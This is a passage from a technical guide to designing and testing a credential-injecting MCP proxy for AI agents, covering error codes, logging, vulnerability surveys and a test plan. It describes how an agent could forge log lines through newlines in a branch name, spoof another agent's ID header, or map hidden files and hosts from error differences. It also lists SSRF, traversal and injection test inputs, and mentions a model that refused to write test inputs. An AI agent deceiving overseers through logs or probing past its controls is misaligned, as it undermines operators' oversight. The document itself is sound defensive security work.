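| `not_found` | The item doesn't exist or is off limits | No | Check the value |
| `rate_limited` | Too many requests | Yes, after the stated delay | Wait |
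| `unavailable` | The proxy could not connect to the upstream | Yes | Try again once, then stop |
| `outcome_unknown` | The connection broke after the proxy sent a change | No | Find out whether the change took effect |
| `internal_error` | Anything else | No | Stop and report the reference |

`outcome_unknown` needs its own code because the agent might otherwise refund a customer twice. Alpic, which advises on designing MCP tools, suggests responding to unknown errors with an instruction to retry immediately and, after the third failure, give the user a link for doing the task by hand. This message exposes no internal details, but following its retry advice would be expensive for refunds. Adobe's *Top level errors* separates input errors, which the client should correct and not retry, from outside service failures, which may be resolved by retrying after a delay.

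MCP has no standard fields for most of this information. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) caused 21 harmless failures on ten public MCP servers and examined what a program could learn from each result without interpreting its text. The program could recognise 18 of the results as failures and choose a broad response to 8 of them. It could not determine the specific cause of any failure or whether repeating the request was safe. Someone reading the text could identify the cause of 19 failures and the faulty tool, field or credential in 18. The test did not include timeouts or half-finished changes, where a retry does the most harm.

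Mehan also tested whether adding a code for the cause helped two small models choose the right response. It made no useful difference. Llama 3.2 chose correctly in 42 of 105 cases without the code and 39 with it, while a smaller Qwen model did so in 6 without it and 5 with it. When the message stated the right action in a sentence, Llama was correct every time and Qwen in 30 cases. This is to be expected, because the sentence contained the answer, and larger models probably need less help. Still, a sentence of advice is easy to add, so the proxy should include one with each code. The code and the retry flag are for the software around the agent.

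### Using the request as the agent sent it

A proxy that replaces placeholders with credentials has two versions of each request, the one the agent sent and the outgoing one that contains the credential. Any request text in the proxy's error messages must come from the agent's version.

The difference is easy to miss when the code overwrites one version with the other. Suppose a service rejects a request because a header has the wrong format, and the proxy quotes the header in an error message. The header contained only a placeholder until the proxy substituted the real key, so the message now exposes the key. For services that expect a token in the URL path, such as Telegram, any message that quotes the URL has the same problem.

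The proxy should keep an unchanged copy of the agent's request and add the credential only to a second copy, which it sends. The function that writes errors receives the first copy and an error code, and has no access to the second copy or the exception, so a careless change to the wording can't expose the credential.

An error message need not include values the operator fixed, such as the address of `acme/shop`, because the agent never sent them. The proxy should quote a value only if it is short and has already passed its pattern. When a value fails, naming the field is usually enough, because the agent already has the value it sent.

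### How much detail to give

CWE-209, an entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, covers error messages that include sensitive information about a program's environment, users or data. CIRCL lists 902 flaws under it. OWASP, a group that publishes security guidance, puts exposed tokens first in its list of risks for MCP. Developers who follow such guidance tend to keep errors brief.

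Designers of tools for agents want longer error messages. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal that has since been accepted, argues that models can correct a bad argument if they see why the server rejected it. It gives the example of Cursor, a coding program whose model tended to send dates in 2024 when the user gave only a day and month. The model did not see the server's explanation, so it repeated the same call three times and the task failed.

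The two sides mostly want to control different information. The security guidance is about the server's environment and data, while the proposal is about the agent's own arguments. A proxy can satisfy both by describing what the agent sent and which values it accepts, and by including nothing from its own state. The requests in the example show how well this works:

| Failure | What the proxy can write | Is it enough? |
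|---|---|---|
| Push to `main` | The only permitted branch is `agent-work` | Yes |
| Refund of 80 euros | `amount` must be between 1 and 5,000 cents | Yes, but the agent may split the refund |
| Expired GitHub token | The operator has to fix this, so stop and report the reference | Yes, since the agent can't renew a token |
| Misspelt column in an SQL query | Unknown column at character 14 of the query | Usually |
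| Unfamiliar message from GitHub | The upstream refused the request | No |

When the SQL query fails, PostgreSQL sends a five-character code for the kind of error and often its position in the query. The proxy can translate the code and return the position, which refers to the agent's own text. It should discard the rest of the response, because PostgreSQL's messages can include names of other columns or values from a table.

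The last case has no good general solution. GitHub may have refused a push because of a new rule in the repository, and the agent would need GitHub's explanation to comply. Without it, the agent will probably try several useless changes before giving up. The operator can find the explanation in the log and add a code for it. That is a reasonable amount of work for a proxy with three or four operations, but it is a lot for one that forwards requests to fifty services, and someone will be tempted to pass the messages through.

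An error that lists permitted values also reveals part of the policy to the agent. In *Agent Sandbox*, mattolson goes further and gives the agent a read-only copy of the proxy's allowlist, with all credential settings removed. mattolson argues that the agent could learn the same things by trying hosts to see which ones respond, and that the file makes this unnecessary.

That argument holds for a short list of well-known hosts, but not for a long list that includes internal ones. An agent is unlikely to guess the name of a company's internal test server, and trying hundreds of names leaves hundreds of refusals in the log, whereas reading the names from a file leaves none. The operator should tell the agent the rules for the operations it needs and leave out internal names and other agents' permissions. None of the proxy's checks should depend on keeping the rules secret.

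### Errors that reveal what exists

Differences in how a proxy responds, including which error it returns, can reveal information. Innocent's proxy replies "Unknown service" if it has no stored credential for the requested service, and otherwise lets the request go ahead. An agent can therefore find out which accounts the company has connected by trying service names.

Kindo's *MCP API errors* describes an interface that returns status 401 for a missing, malformed or revoked key and 403 for a valid key whose owner lacks a particular permission. The distinction helps an administrator set up an account, but it also lets someone with a stolen key confirm that the key is valid.

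If the proxy answers "not permitted" for files that exist outside the permitted area but "not found" for files that don't exist, an agent can map the disk one name at a time. The proxy should return the same code and the same sentence in both cases. GitHub's API does this for private repositories by answering 404, "not found", to callers who have no access.

The time a reply takes can also reveal whether a repository exists. If the proxy contacts GitHub before refusing a request for a repository the agent isn't allowed to use, the refusal may take longer when that repository exists. The proxy should check the request against its own rules first and refuse it without contacting GitHub.

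Accurate errors do little harm within the permitted area. An agent that is allowed to list every issue in `acme/shop` learns nothing new when told that issue 9,999 doesn't exist. Outside that area, an error that combines "not found" and "not permitted" will sometimes lead an agent to look for a typo when the real problem is a missing permission. The log should record the actual reason so that the operator can tell the agent's user.

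### Logs are also output

Removing a secret from the reply doesn't help much if the secret goes into the log instead. The Python library has this weakness by default, because it writes the full text of an unexpected exception to the server's log instead of the model's context.

Several MCP servers exposed credentials in their logs during 2026:

- The server for Grafana, a monitoring program, passed its debug setting on to an HTTP library, which then logged every outgoing request with its `Authorization` header. Aikido's *mcp-grafana is vulnerable to Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File* (2026) lists version 0.15.1 as fixed.
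- n8n-mcp, a server for the automation program n8n, logged the full arguments of tool calls before any redaction. One of its tools manages credentials, so its arguments could include them, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-42282* (2026) explains.
- Splunk (2026) reported that its own MCP server stored users' session and authorization tokens in clear text in an internal log. By default, only administrators could read that log, but the company still gave the flaw a severity of 7.2.

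Splunk was right to treat the flaw as serious, because administrators of a log system have no reason to sign in as other users. Logs can also be copied to other systems. Doppler, which sells software for managing secrets, describes a server that sends its logged headers to a central platform, where an intruder searches them for key formats six months later. Doppler also warns about crash dumps, which are copies of a program's memory and contain every credential the program had loaded.

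Sometimes the agent or its client can read the log. mcp-searxng sent its log messages to the connected client. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes credentials leaking through chat logs and files that every user of a machine can read. Expert Insights' *AI Coding Agents Can Be Tricked Into Leaking Your GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that in March 2026, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust obtained GitHub tokens from an AI coding agent's task history and container logs after manipulating a branch name.

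The proxy should build log records as it builds replies, from a fixed list of fields. For the failed fetch, the record could be:

```json
{"time": "2026-11-24T09:14:02Z", "reference": "e-7f3a91c2",
 "agent": "bug-fixer", "operation": "fetch", "pull_request": 381,
 "decision": "permitted", "destination": "github.com",
 "credential": "github-shop", "result": "not_found", "duration_ms": 412}
```

The `credential` field holds the operator's name for the token, not the token itself. Logged together with the destination, that name would reveal a redirected key. Docker Sandboxes sent out such a key, and the log showed only a permitted connection.

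| Record | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Time, agent, operation and rule | `Authorization` headers, cookies and tokens |
| Values that passed their patterns | Complete request and reply bodies |
| Name of the credential and the host that received it | URLs as sent, if they can contain a token |
| Decision, result code and duration | Environment variables and full command lines |

Adobe's *Protecting secrets* gives a similar list of things to leave out. Innocent's sample record replaces the request body with a hash, a short fingerprint that lets an investigator confirm later what the agent sent. This works well for a long text, but a refund request has so few possible contents that anyone with the log could hash each one until one matched. The proxy can prevent this by including a secret key in the calculation.

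Operators still need stack traces to repair the proxy. They can scrub the traces, keep them in a separate store that only the proxy's maintainers can open, and delete them after a few days. Full request logging should stay off while real credentials are in use, because debug modes like the one in the Grafana server print whatever the library sends. A developer who needs that output can reproduce the fault with a key that protects nothing of value.

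### Forged and misleading entries

Agents write part of every log record, so they can also use the log to deceive. In a plain text log, a branch name that contains a line break starts a new line, and the agent controls what comes after it:

```
09:14:02 refused push branch=main
09:14:03 permitted push branch=main approved_by=operator
```

The proxy wrote only the first line, and the second is the rest of the agent's branch name. A JSON encoder prevents this, as it does in replies, and also escapes control characters that could erase or recolour text in the operator's terminal.

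Innocent's test requests identify the agent through an `X-Agent-ID` header, which the agent's own program fills in. An agent could therefore send another agent's name and have its own actions blamed on that agent. The proxy should take the name from something the agent can't choose, such as the network connection that the operator assigned to its container.

An investigator will want to see the values that made the proxy refuse a request, but they may be very long, or may include a user's password that an agent put in the wrong field. The proxy should record the field, the reason for the refusal and the length of the value in the main log. A shortened and scrubbed copy of the value can go to the restricted store. If the operator uses a language model to review the logs, the model will read text that an attacker may have written, so it should have no access to the proxy's settings or credentials.

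The proxy should send its log records to storage outside the agent's environment, using an account that can add records but not change or delete them. It should write one record before it contacts the upstream and another when the reply arrives, so that a crash in between still leaves a trace. Limiting the agent's request rate keeps the agent from filling the disk or hiding an important entry among a large number of refusals.

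If a credential does get into a log, the operator has to replace it, because deleting the entry doesn't remove the copies. In a study of published skills, Chen and colleagues found that after developers removed credentials from 107 repositories, more than 50 independent copies still contained them. A log that a company forwards to a central platform and backs up every night is just as hard to clean.

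## How common these faults are and how to test for them

Since 2025, researchers have tried to count how many MCP servers have the kinds of flaws described so far in individual programs. Their results range from most servers to fewer than one in a hundred, mainly because they counted different things.

### What the surveys counted

Some of the highest figures come from Endor Labs' 2025 report on software dependencies, as cited in *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* (Kennedy, 2026). Of 2,614 MCP implementations, 82 per cent used file operations prone to path traversal. Interfaces related to code injection appeared in 67 per cent, those related to command injection in 34 per cent, and those related to SQL injection in 6 per cent.

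A server can use a risky interface without having an exploitable flaw. For example, a server that reads files for an agent has to open files, so it would count towards the 82 per cent even if its path check were perfect.

BlueRock, another security company, scanned over 7,000 publicly exposed servers for SSRF and found 36.7 per cent "potentially vulnerable", according to Security Horror's blog post *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026). The post then drops "potentially" and refers to more than 2,500 "vulnerable servers". Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* describes BlueRock's main example, MarkItDown's server, which could fetch cloud credentials if it ran on an Amazon machine with the older version of the metadata service. Microsoft replied that this posed no significant risk, because a user would have to use the feature outside its intended design. The same tool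 on a laptop has no such credentials to fetch, so scanning the code alone can't show how dangerous it is.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often a scanner is wrong by searching the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry for 31 patterns and checking 42 findings of each kind by hand. Of the findings for web requests with no check on the destination, 30 were real, compared with only 7 for command injection, because a pattern can detect that a program starts a shell but not whether the agent's text reaches it. One person made all these judgements, and the study did not look for path traversal.

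In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested running servers instead of code. In July 2026, Padilla's program sent test requests to 414 servers on the public internet and flagged possible SSRF on 29 and possible command injection (which here includes SQL injection) on 38.

| What the study counted | SSRF | Command injection |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that use a related interface (Endor Labs) | – | 34% |
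| Servers that a scan called potentially vulnerable (BlueRock) | 36.7% | – |
| Running servers that a test program flagged (Padilla) | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| Servers whose code matched a pattern (Kraishan) | 1.33% | 1.06% |
| The same, corrected for false alarms (Kraishan) | 0.95% | 0.18% |

Padilla confirmed 68 flaws of all kinds by hand, but some of the evidence is indirect. One server took 11.9 seconds to answer when asked to fetch the cloud metadata address and 0.3 seconds for an address that leads nowhere. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the metadata service. The delay suggests only that the server tried to connect, because an attempt that gets no answer also takes a long time.

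The strictest way to test for a flaw is to trigger it. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 new flaws by getting an agent to trigger them. It also tested two existing scanners on 130 servers that experts had judged free of such flaws, and the scanners wrongly flagged 24.6 and 43.1 per cent of them. On 130 servers with known flaws, the same scanners missed 73.1 and 63.8 per cent, while the researchers' own tool missed 7.7 per cent. This last comparison favours their tool because it had originally discovered 67 of those 130 flaws.

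These error rates matter for interpreting *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026), which found at least one weakness in 191 of 222 Python repositories, or 86 per cent. The study relied on automatic analysis, which for some repositories included the scanner with the 24.6 per cent false-alarm rate.

Li and Gao (2025), however, found only 4 false alarms when they hand-checked 41 of the 377 servers that their tool had flagged in one registry (*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*). They counted a server as vulnerable if a tool's parameter reached a dangerous function without any check. Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose purpose is to run commands, so a server can count as vulnerable in one study but not in the other.

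In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company TrendAI used language models to search 19,000 repositories for vulnerabilities. The first model reported 17,558, and a second pass left just over 15,000. They gave a random 2,287 of these to another model, which kept 438, and then confirmed 93 by hand. SQL injection was the most common kind, followed by remote code execution and path traversal.

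From this they estimate that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories are exploitable, most likely about 770. The 93 confirmed cases are 4.1 per cent of the sampled findings, but for the central estimate the researchers mistakenly applied that rate to 19,000 repositories instead of the 15,000 findings. The corrected calculation gives about 610 flaws, some of which share a repository.

### How far the figures apply to a private proxy

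Endor Labs, BlueRock and TrendAI sell security products, and alarming results help their business. It is therefore worth checking what they counted, but their commercial interest doesn't justify dismissing the results. Oliveira and Fiser, for instance, discarded most of the findings from their models. Academic researchers also benefit when their tool finds more than its rivals.

Public servers may be more or less secure than private ones. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) classed over half of the projects it examined as low-value or abandoned. Padilla found that 41.6 per cent of the servers confirmed on one day were gone three days later. A company's internal proxy probably gets more care than a hobby project, but it also holds more valuable credentials, and fewer outsiders look for its flaws.

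An operator who installs someone else's MCP server can't rely on its reputation either. TrendAI found 4,982 issues in 2,259 of 9,695 servers, and servers with a verification badge had nearly as many on average as those without. In Kraishan's data, a project's star count had almost no correlation with its number of findings.

### A test plan for the example

An operator can't tell from these averages whether a particular proxy has these faults, so the operator has to test it. The test uses a copy of the proxy with the same code and rules but fake credentials, connected to fake versions of GitHub and the payments API that record every byte they receive. A test DNS server lets the operator choose which address a name resolves to. The copy has to trust a test certificate authority and accept the fake services' addresses, but neither exception should ever be added to the real proxy's configuration.

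A script in the agent's container sends the test requests, rather than a language model, which may tidy up a strange value before sending it. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, the model kept rewriting the test value into a harmless one and sent it unchanged only after several rounds. Until then, a server with no checks would have looked safe. Ordinary web clients also tidy up paths, but the command-line client curl leaves them unchanged if the tester adds `--path-as-is`.

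The script first sends requests that the proxy should permit, since a proxy that is broken or switched off would pass every refusal test. It then sends these inputs:

| Part | Input | Rule it tests | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `http://api.payments.example/v1/charges/ch_42` | Only `https` | `invalid_value`, no DNS lookup |
| Host | `https://api.payments.example.other.example/v1/charges/ch_42` | The whole host name must match | `invalid_value`, no DNS lookup |
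| Host | `https://user@api.payments.example/v1/charges/ch_42` | No user name in the URL | `invalid_value`, no DNS lookup |
| Address | A charge lookup while the test DNS server answers `64:ff9b::7f00:1` | No internal address in any spelling | `internal_error`, no connection |
| Redirect | A charge lookup that the fake API redirects to a second server | No redirects | `internal_error`, nothing reaches the second server |
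| Subcommand | `git -C . push origin agent-work` | The subcommand comes first | `invalid_value`, Git does not start |
| Option | `git push --force origin agent-work` | Only listed options | `invalid_value`, Git does not start |
| Option | `git fetch origin -main` | The pattern must match the whole value | `invalid_value`, Git does not start |
| File path | `shared/salaries.csv`, where `shared` links to another directory | The resolved path stays under the root | `not_found` |
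| URL path | `/v1/charges/../charges/ch_42` | No `..` | `invalid_value` |
| URL path | `/v1/charges/ch%5F42` | No percent signs | `invalid_value` |
| Method | PATCH to `/repos/acme/shop/issues/271` | Method and path match together | `invalid_value` |
| Body | A refund with `"amount": 500` written twice | No repeated field names | `invalid_value` |
| Body | A valid refund with an extra field, `"test": 1` | No unknown fields | `invalid_value` |
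| Response | The fake GitHub adds a `Set-Cookie` header and a `temp_clone_token` field to an issue | Only permitted fields and headers | The agent gets the issue without either |

Each input differs from a permitted request in as few ways as possible. For example, the path with `..` leads back to a permitted charge, so only the rule against `..` can block it. If the path led to `/v1/keys`, another rule might block it, and the test could then pass even if the rule against `..` were missing.

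After each request, the script compares the reply to the agent, the reason in the proxy's log, and the fake services' records. Checking the services' records catches a proxy that returns a refusal to the agent after it has already forwarded the request.

### The canary test

A canary secret is a unique fake credential that a tester plants and then searches for to find leaks. Chen and colleagues used the same idea to find leaks in agent skills. The test for a proxy has six steps.

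1. **Create the canaries.** Generate a different random value of about 40 characters for each credential, so that a leaked value identifies its source. Include a few characters such as `+` and `/`, which change under percent-encoding, if the credential's format allows them.

2. **Install them exactly as the operator installs the real credentials.** Then send one permitted request for each and confirm that the fake service received the canary. If the proxy never loaded a canary, a search for it will find nothing and prove nothing.

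3. **Force every failure the proxy can meet.** The fake services can produce nearly all of them:

| Failure | How the tester causes it |
|---|---|
| Timeout | The fake service accepts the connection and never answers |
| Bad certificate | It presents a certificate for another host name |
| Status 401 | It rejects the credential and repeats the request's headers in the reply |
| Status 500 | It returns an error page with the headers in Base64 |
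| Malformed response | It sends JSON that breaks off just after a copy of the canary |
| Crash | The tester kills the proxy while it waits for a reply, then restarts it |

When the fake service presents a bad certificate, its record matters as much as the reply, because the proxy should close the connection before sending the canary. The malformed response is useful because some parsers quote the text around an error. For the broker, the tester can also remove the Git program or fill the disk.

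4. **Collect everything the agent can read.** From inside the agent's container, and with the agent's user account, save all replies with their headers, the environment variables, every readable file, the list of running programs with their arguments, and any log messages that the proxy sends to the agent's client. Unpack compressed files. Collect the proxy's own logs and crash dumps separately, since the canary should not be in the logs either.

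5. **Search for the canary in several forms.** This Python function produces pieces of the plain, percent-encoded and Base64 forms:

```python
from base64 import b64encode
from urllib.parse import quote

def search_pieces(secret, size=12):
    forms = [secret, quote(secret, safe="")]
    for shift in range(3):
        text = b64encode(b"x" * shift + secret.encode()).decode()
        forms.append(text.rstrip("=")[4:-4])
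    return {form[i:i + size]
            for form in forms
            for i in range(len(form) - size + 1)}
```

The loop covers the three ways Base64 can group the secret's characters and cuts off both ends of each encoding, because neighbouring text can change them. Searching for 12-character pieces finds both whole and partial copies. Twelve random characters almost never turn up by chance, but the search misses a program that prints only the last four characters of a key. The search should ignore letter case, because some programs write percent codes in lower case.

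6. **Test the search.** Put one copy of the canary in each form into a file in the agent's container and confirm that the search finds them all. Then delete the file.

If the search finds a canary anywhere else, the tester fixes the fault, replaces the canary with a new one and repeats the whole test. A new value prevents old copies from causing false alarms.

Padilla's test program included a simpler version of this test, which sent malformed messages and looked for stack traces and internal paths in the replies. It flagged 18 of the 414 servers for exposing tokens or similar data.

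### Generated inputs

The 15 inputs in the table cover faults someone has already thought of. To look for others, the tester can use fuzzing, in which a program generates thousands of requests. The simplest generator takes a permitted request and makes random changes, such as repeating a field, inserting an unusual character or replacing a value with a very long one.

Nobody can write down the expected result for each generated request. The tester instead states properties that must hold for all of them:

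- The fake services receive only requests that match the operator's rules.
- No reply contains a piece of a canary.
- Every refusal uses one of the proxy's own error codes.
- The proxy keeps running.

Property-based testing libraries, such as Hypothesis for Python, reduce a failing input to the smallest one they can find that still fails, which makes the cause easier to find. The tester should keep that input as a permanent test.

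Random changes rarely produce an input that passes several checks and fails at the last one. A better generator scores each input by how far it got and builds new ones from those with the highest scores. Sun and colleagues found that their tool triggered flaws in 120 of 130 vulnerable servers when it chose its starting inputs by score, but in only 77 when it chose them at random. They also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to write most test inputs, so an operator who uses a model for this should check that it produced any inputs.

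A generator misses the kinds of input its author doesn't know about. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44430* (2026) describes a flaw in the MCP Registry, which fetches a key file from a domain that a publisher names. Before version 1.7.7, the Registry relied on its language's standard library to detect internal addresses so that it could refuse them. The library's checks missed several kinds of IPv6 address, including 6to4 and NAT64 addresses, which contain an IPv4 address. The address in the test table is a NAT64 address for the proxy's own machine. A generator that wrote every internal address in every IPv6 form would have found this flaw, but only if its author knew about those forms.

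### Comparing parsers

Several of the worst flaws described in earlier sections arose because two programs read the same input differently. A tester can look for such disagreements by giving each input to both parsers and comparing the results. The comparison covers the scheme, host, port and path of a URL, or the amount of a refund and the charge being refunded.

The two parsers may disagree about an input that the proxy refuses, because the upstream never receives it. The test fails only if the proxy permits an input and the two readings differ:

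| Input | Proxy's reading | Second program's reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal charge URL | `api.payments.example` | `api.payments.example` | Pass |
| A URL with a backslash | Refused | Another host | Pass |
| A refund with two different amounts | 500 | 500,000 | Fail |

The second parser depends on the type of proxy. In an HTTP proxy, it is the library that makes the connection. For a Git push, the tester can send the same data to a real Git server with a test repository, then compare the branches that changed with the list the proxy read. This test would have shown that GitProxy checked only the first branch.

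The comparison has to use the bytes that leave the proxy, unlike the tests in the first draft of OpenShell's path fix.

The operator can't run GitHub's or the payments company's parser. Some companies offer a test account where the operator can try unusual but harmless requests if the terms allow it, but the results hold only until the company changes its software. For these upstreams, the operator can only confirm that the proxy lets no unusual spelling through.

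### What a clean result means

If every test passes, the tester knows only that one version of the proxy, in one configuration, refused the inputs tried and released no canary in the forms and places searched. Generated inputs support a slightly stronger claim. If 3,000 independent inputs produce no failure, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than about 0.1 per cent of the inputs from that generator would fail (three divided by the number of tests). This limit doesn't apply to an agent that looks for weaknesses, because it doesn't choose its requests at random and needs to find only one input that fails, even if such inputs are one in a million.

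The fake services also limit these tests, because they return only the errors that the tester imagined, and the real GitHub may one day return something else. A canary test can't detect leaks of secrets that the proxy obtains while running, such as new access tokens, unless the fake service issues canaries for those too. None of these tests covers harmful requests that the rules permit, such as a refund for a customer who isn't owed one.

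The operator should rerun the tests after every change to the proxy, its rules or its libraries, and before installing a new version of someone else's MCP server. These servers change often. Of the 8,900 servers in Kraishan's study with more than one version, 51 per cent had changed their description, packages or network address between versions, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Half of the servers that changed did so within a day of their first release.
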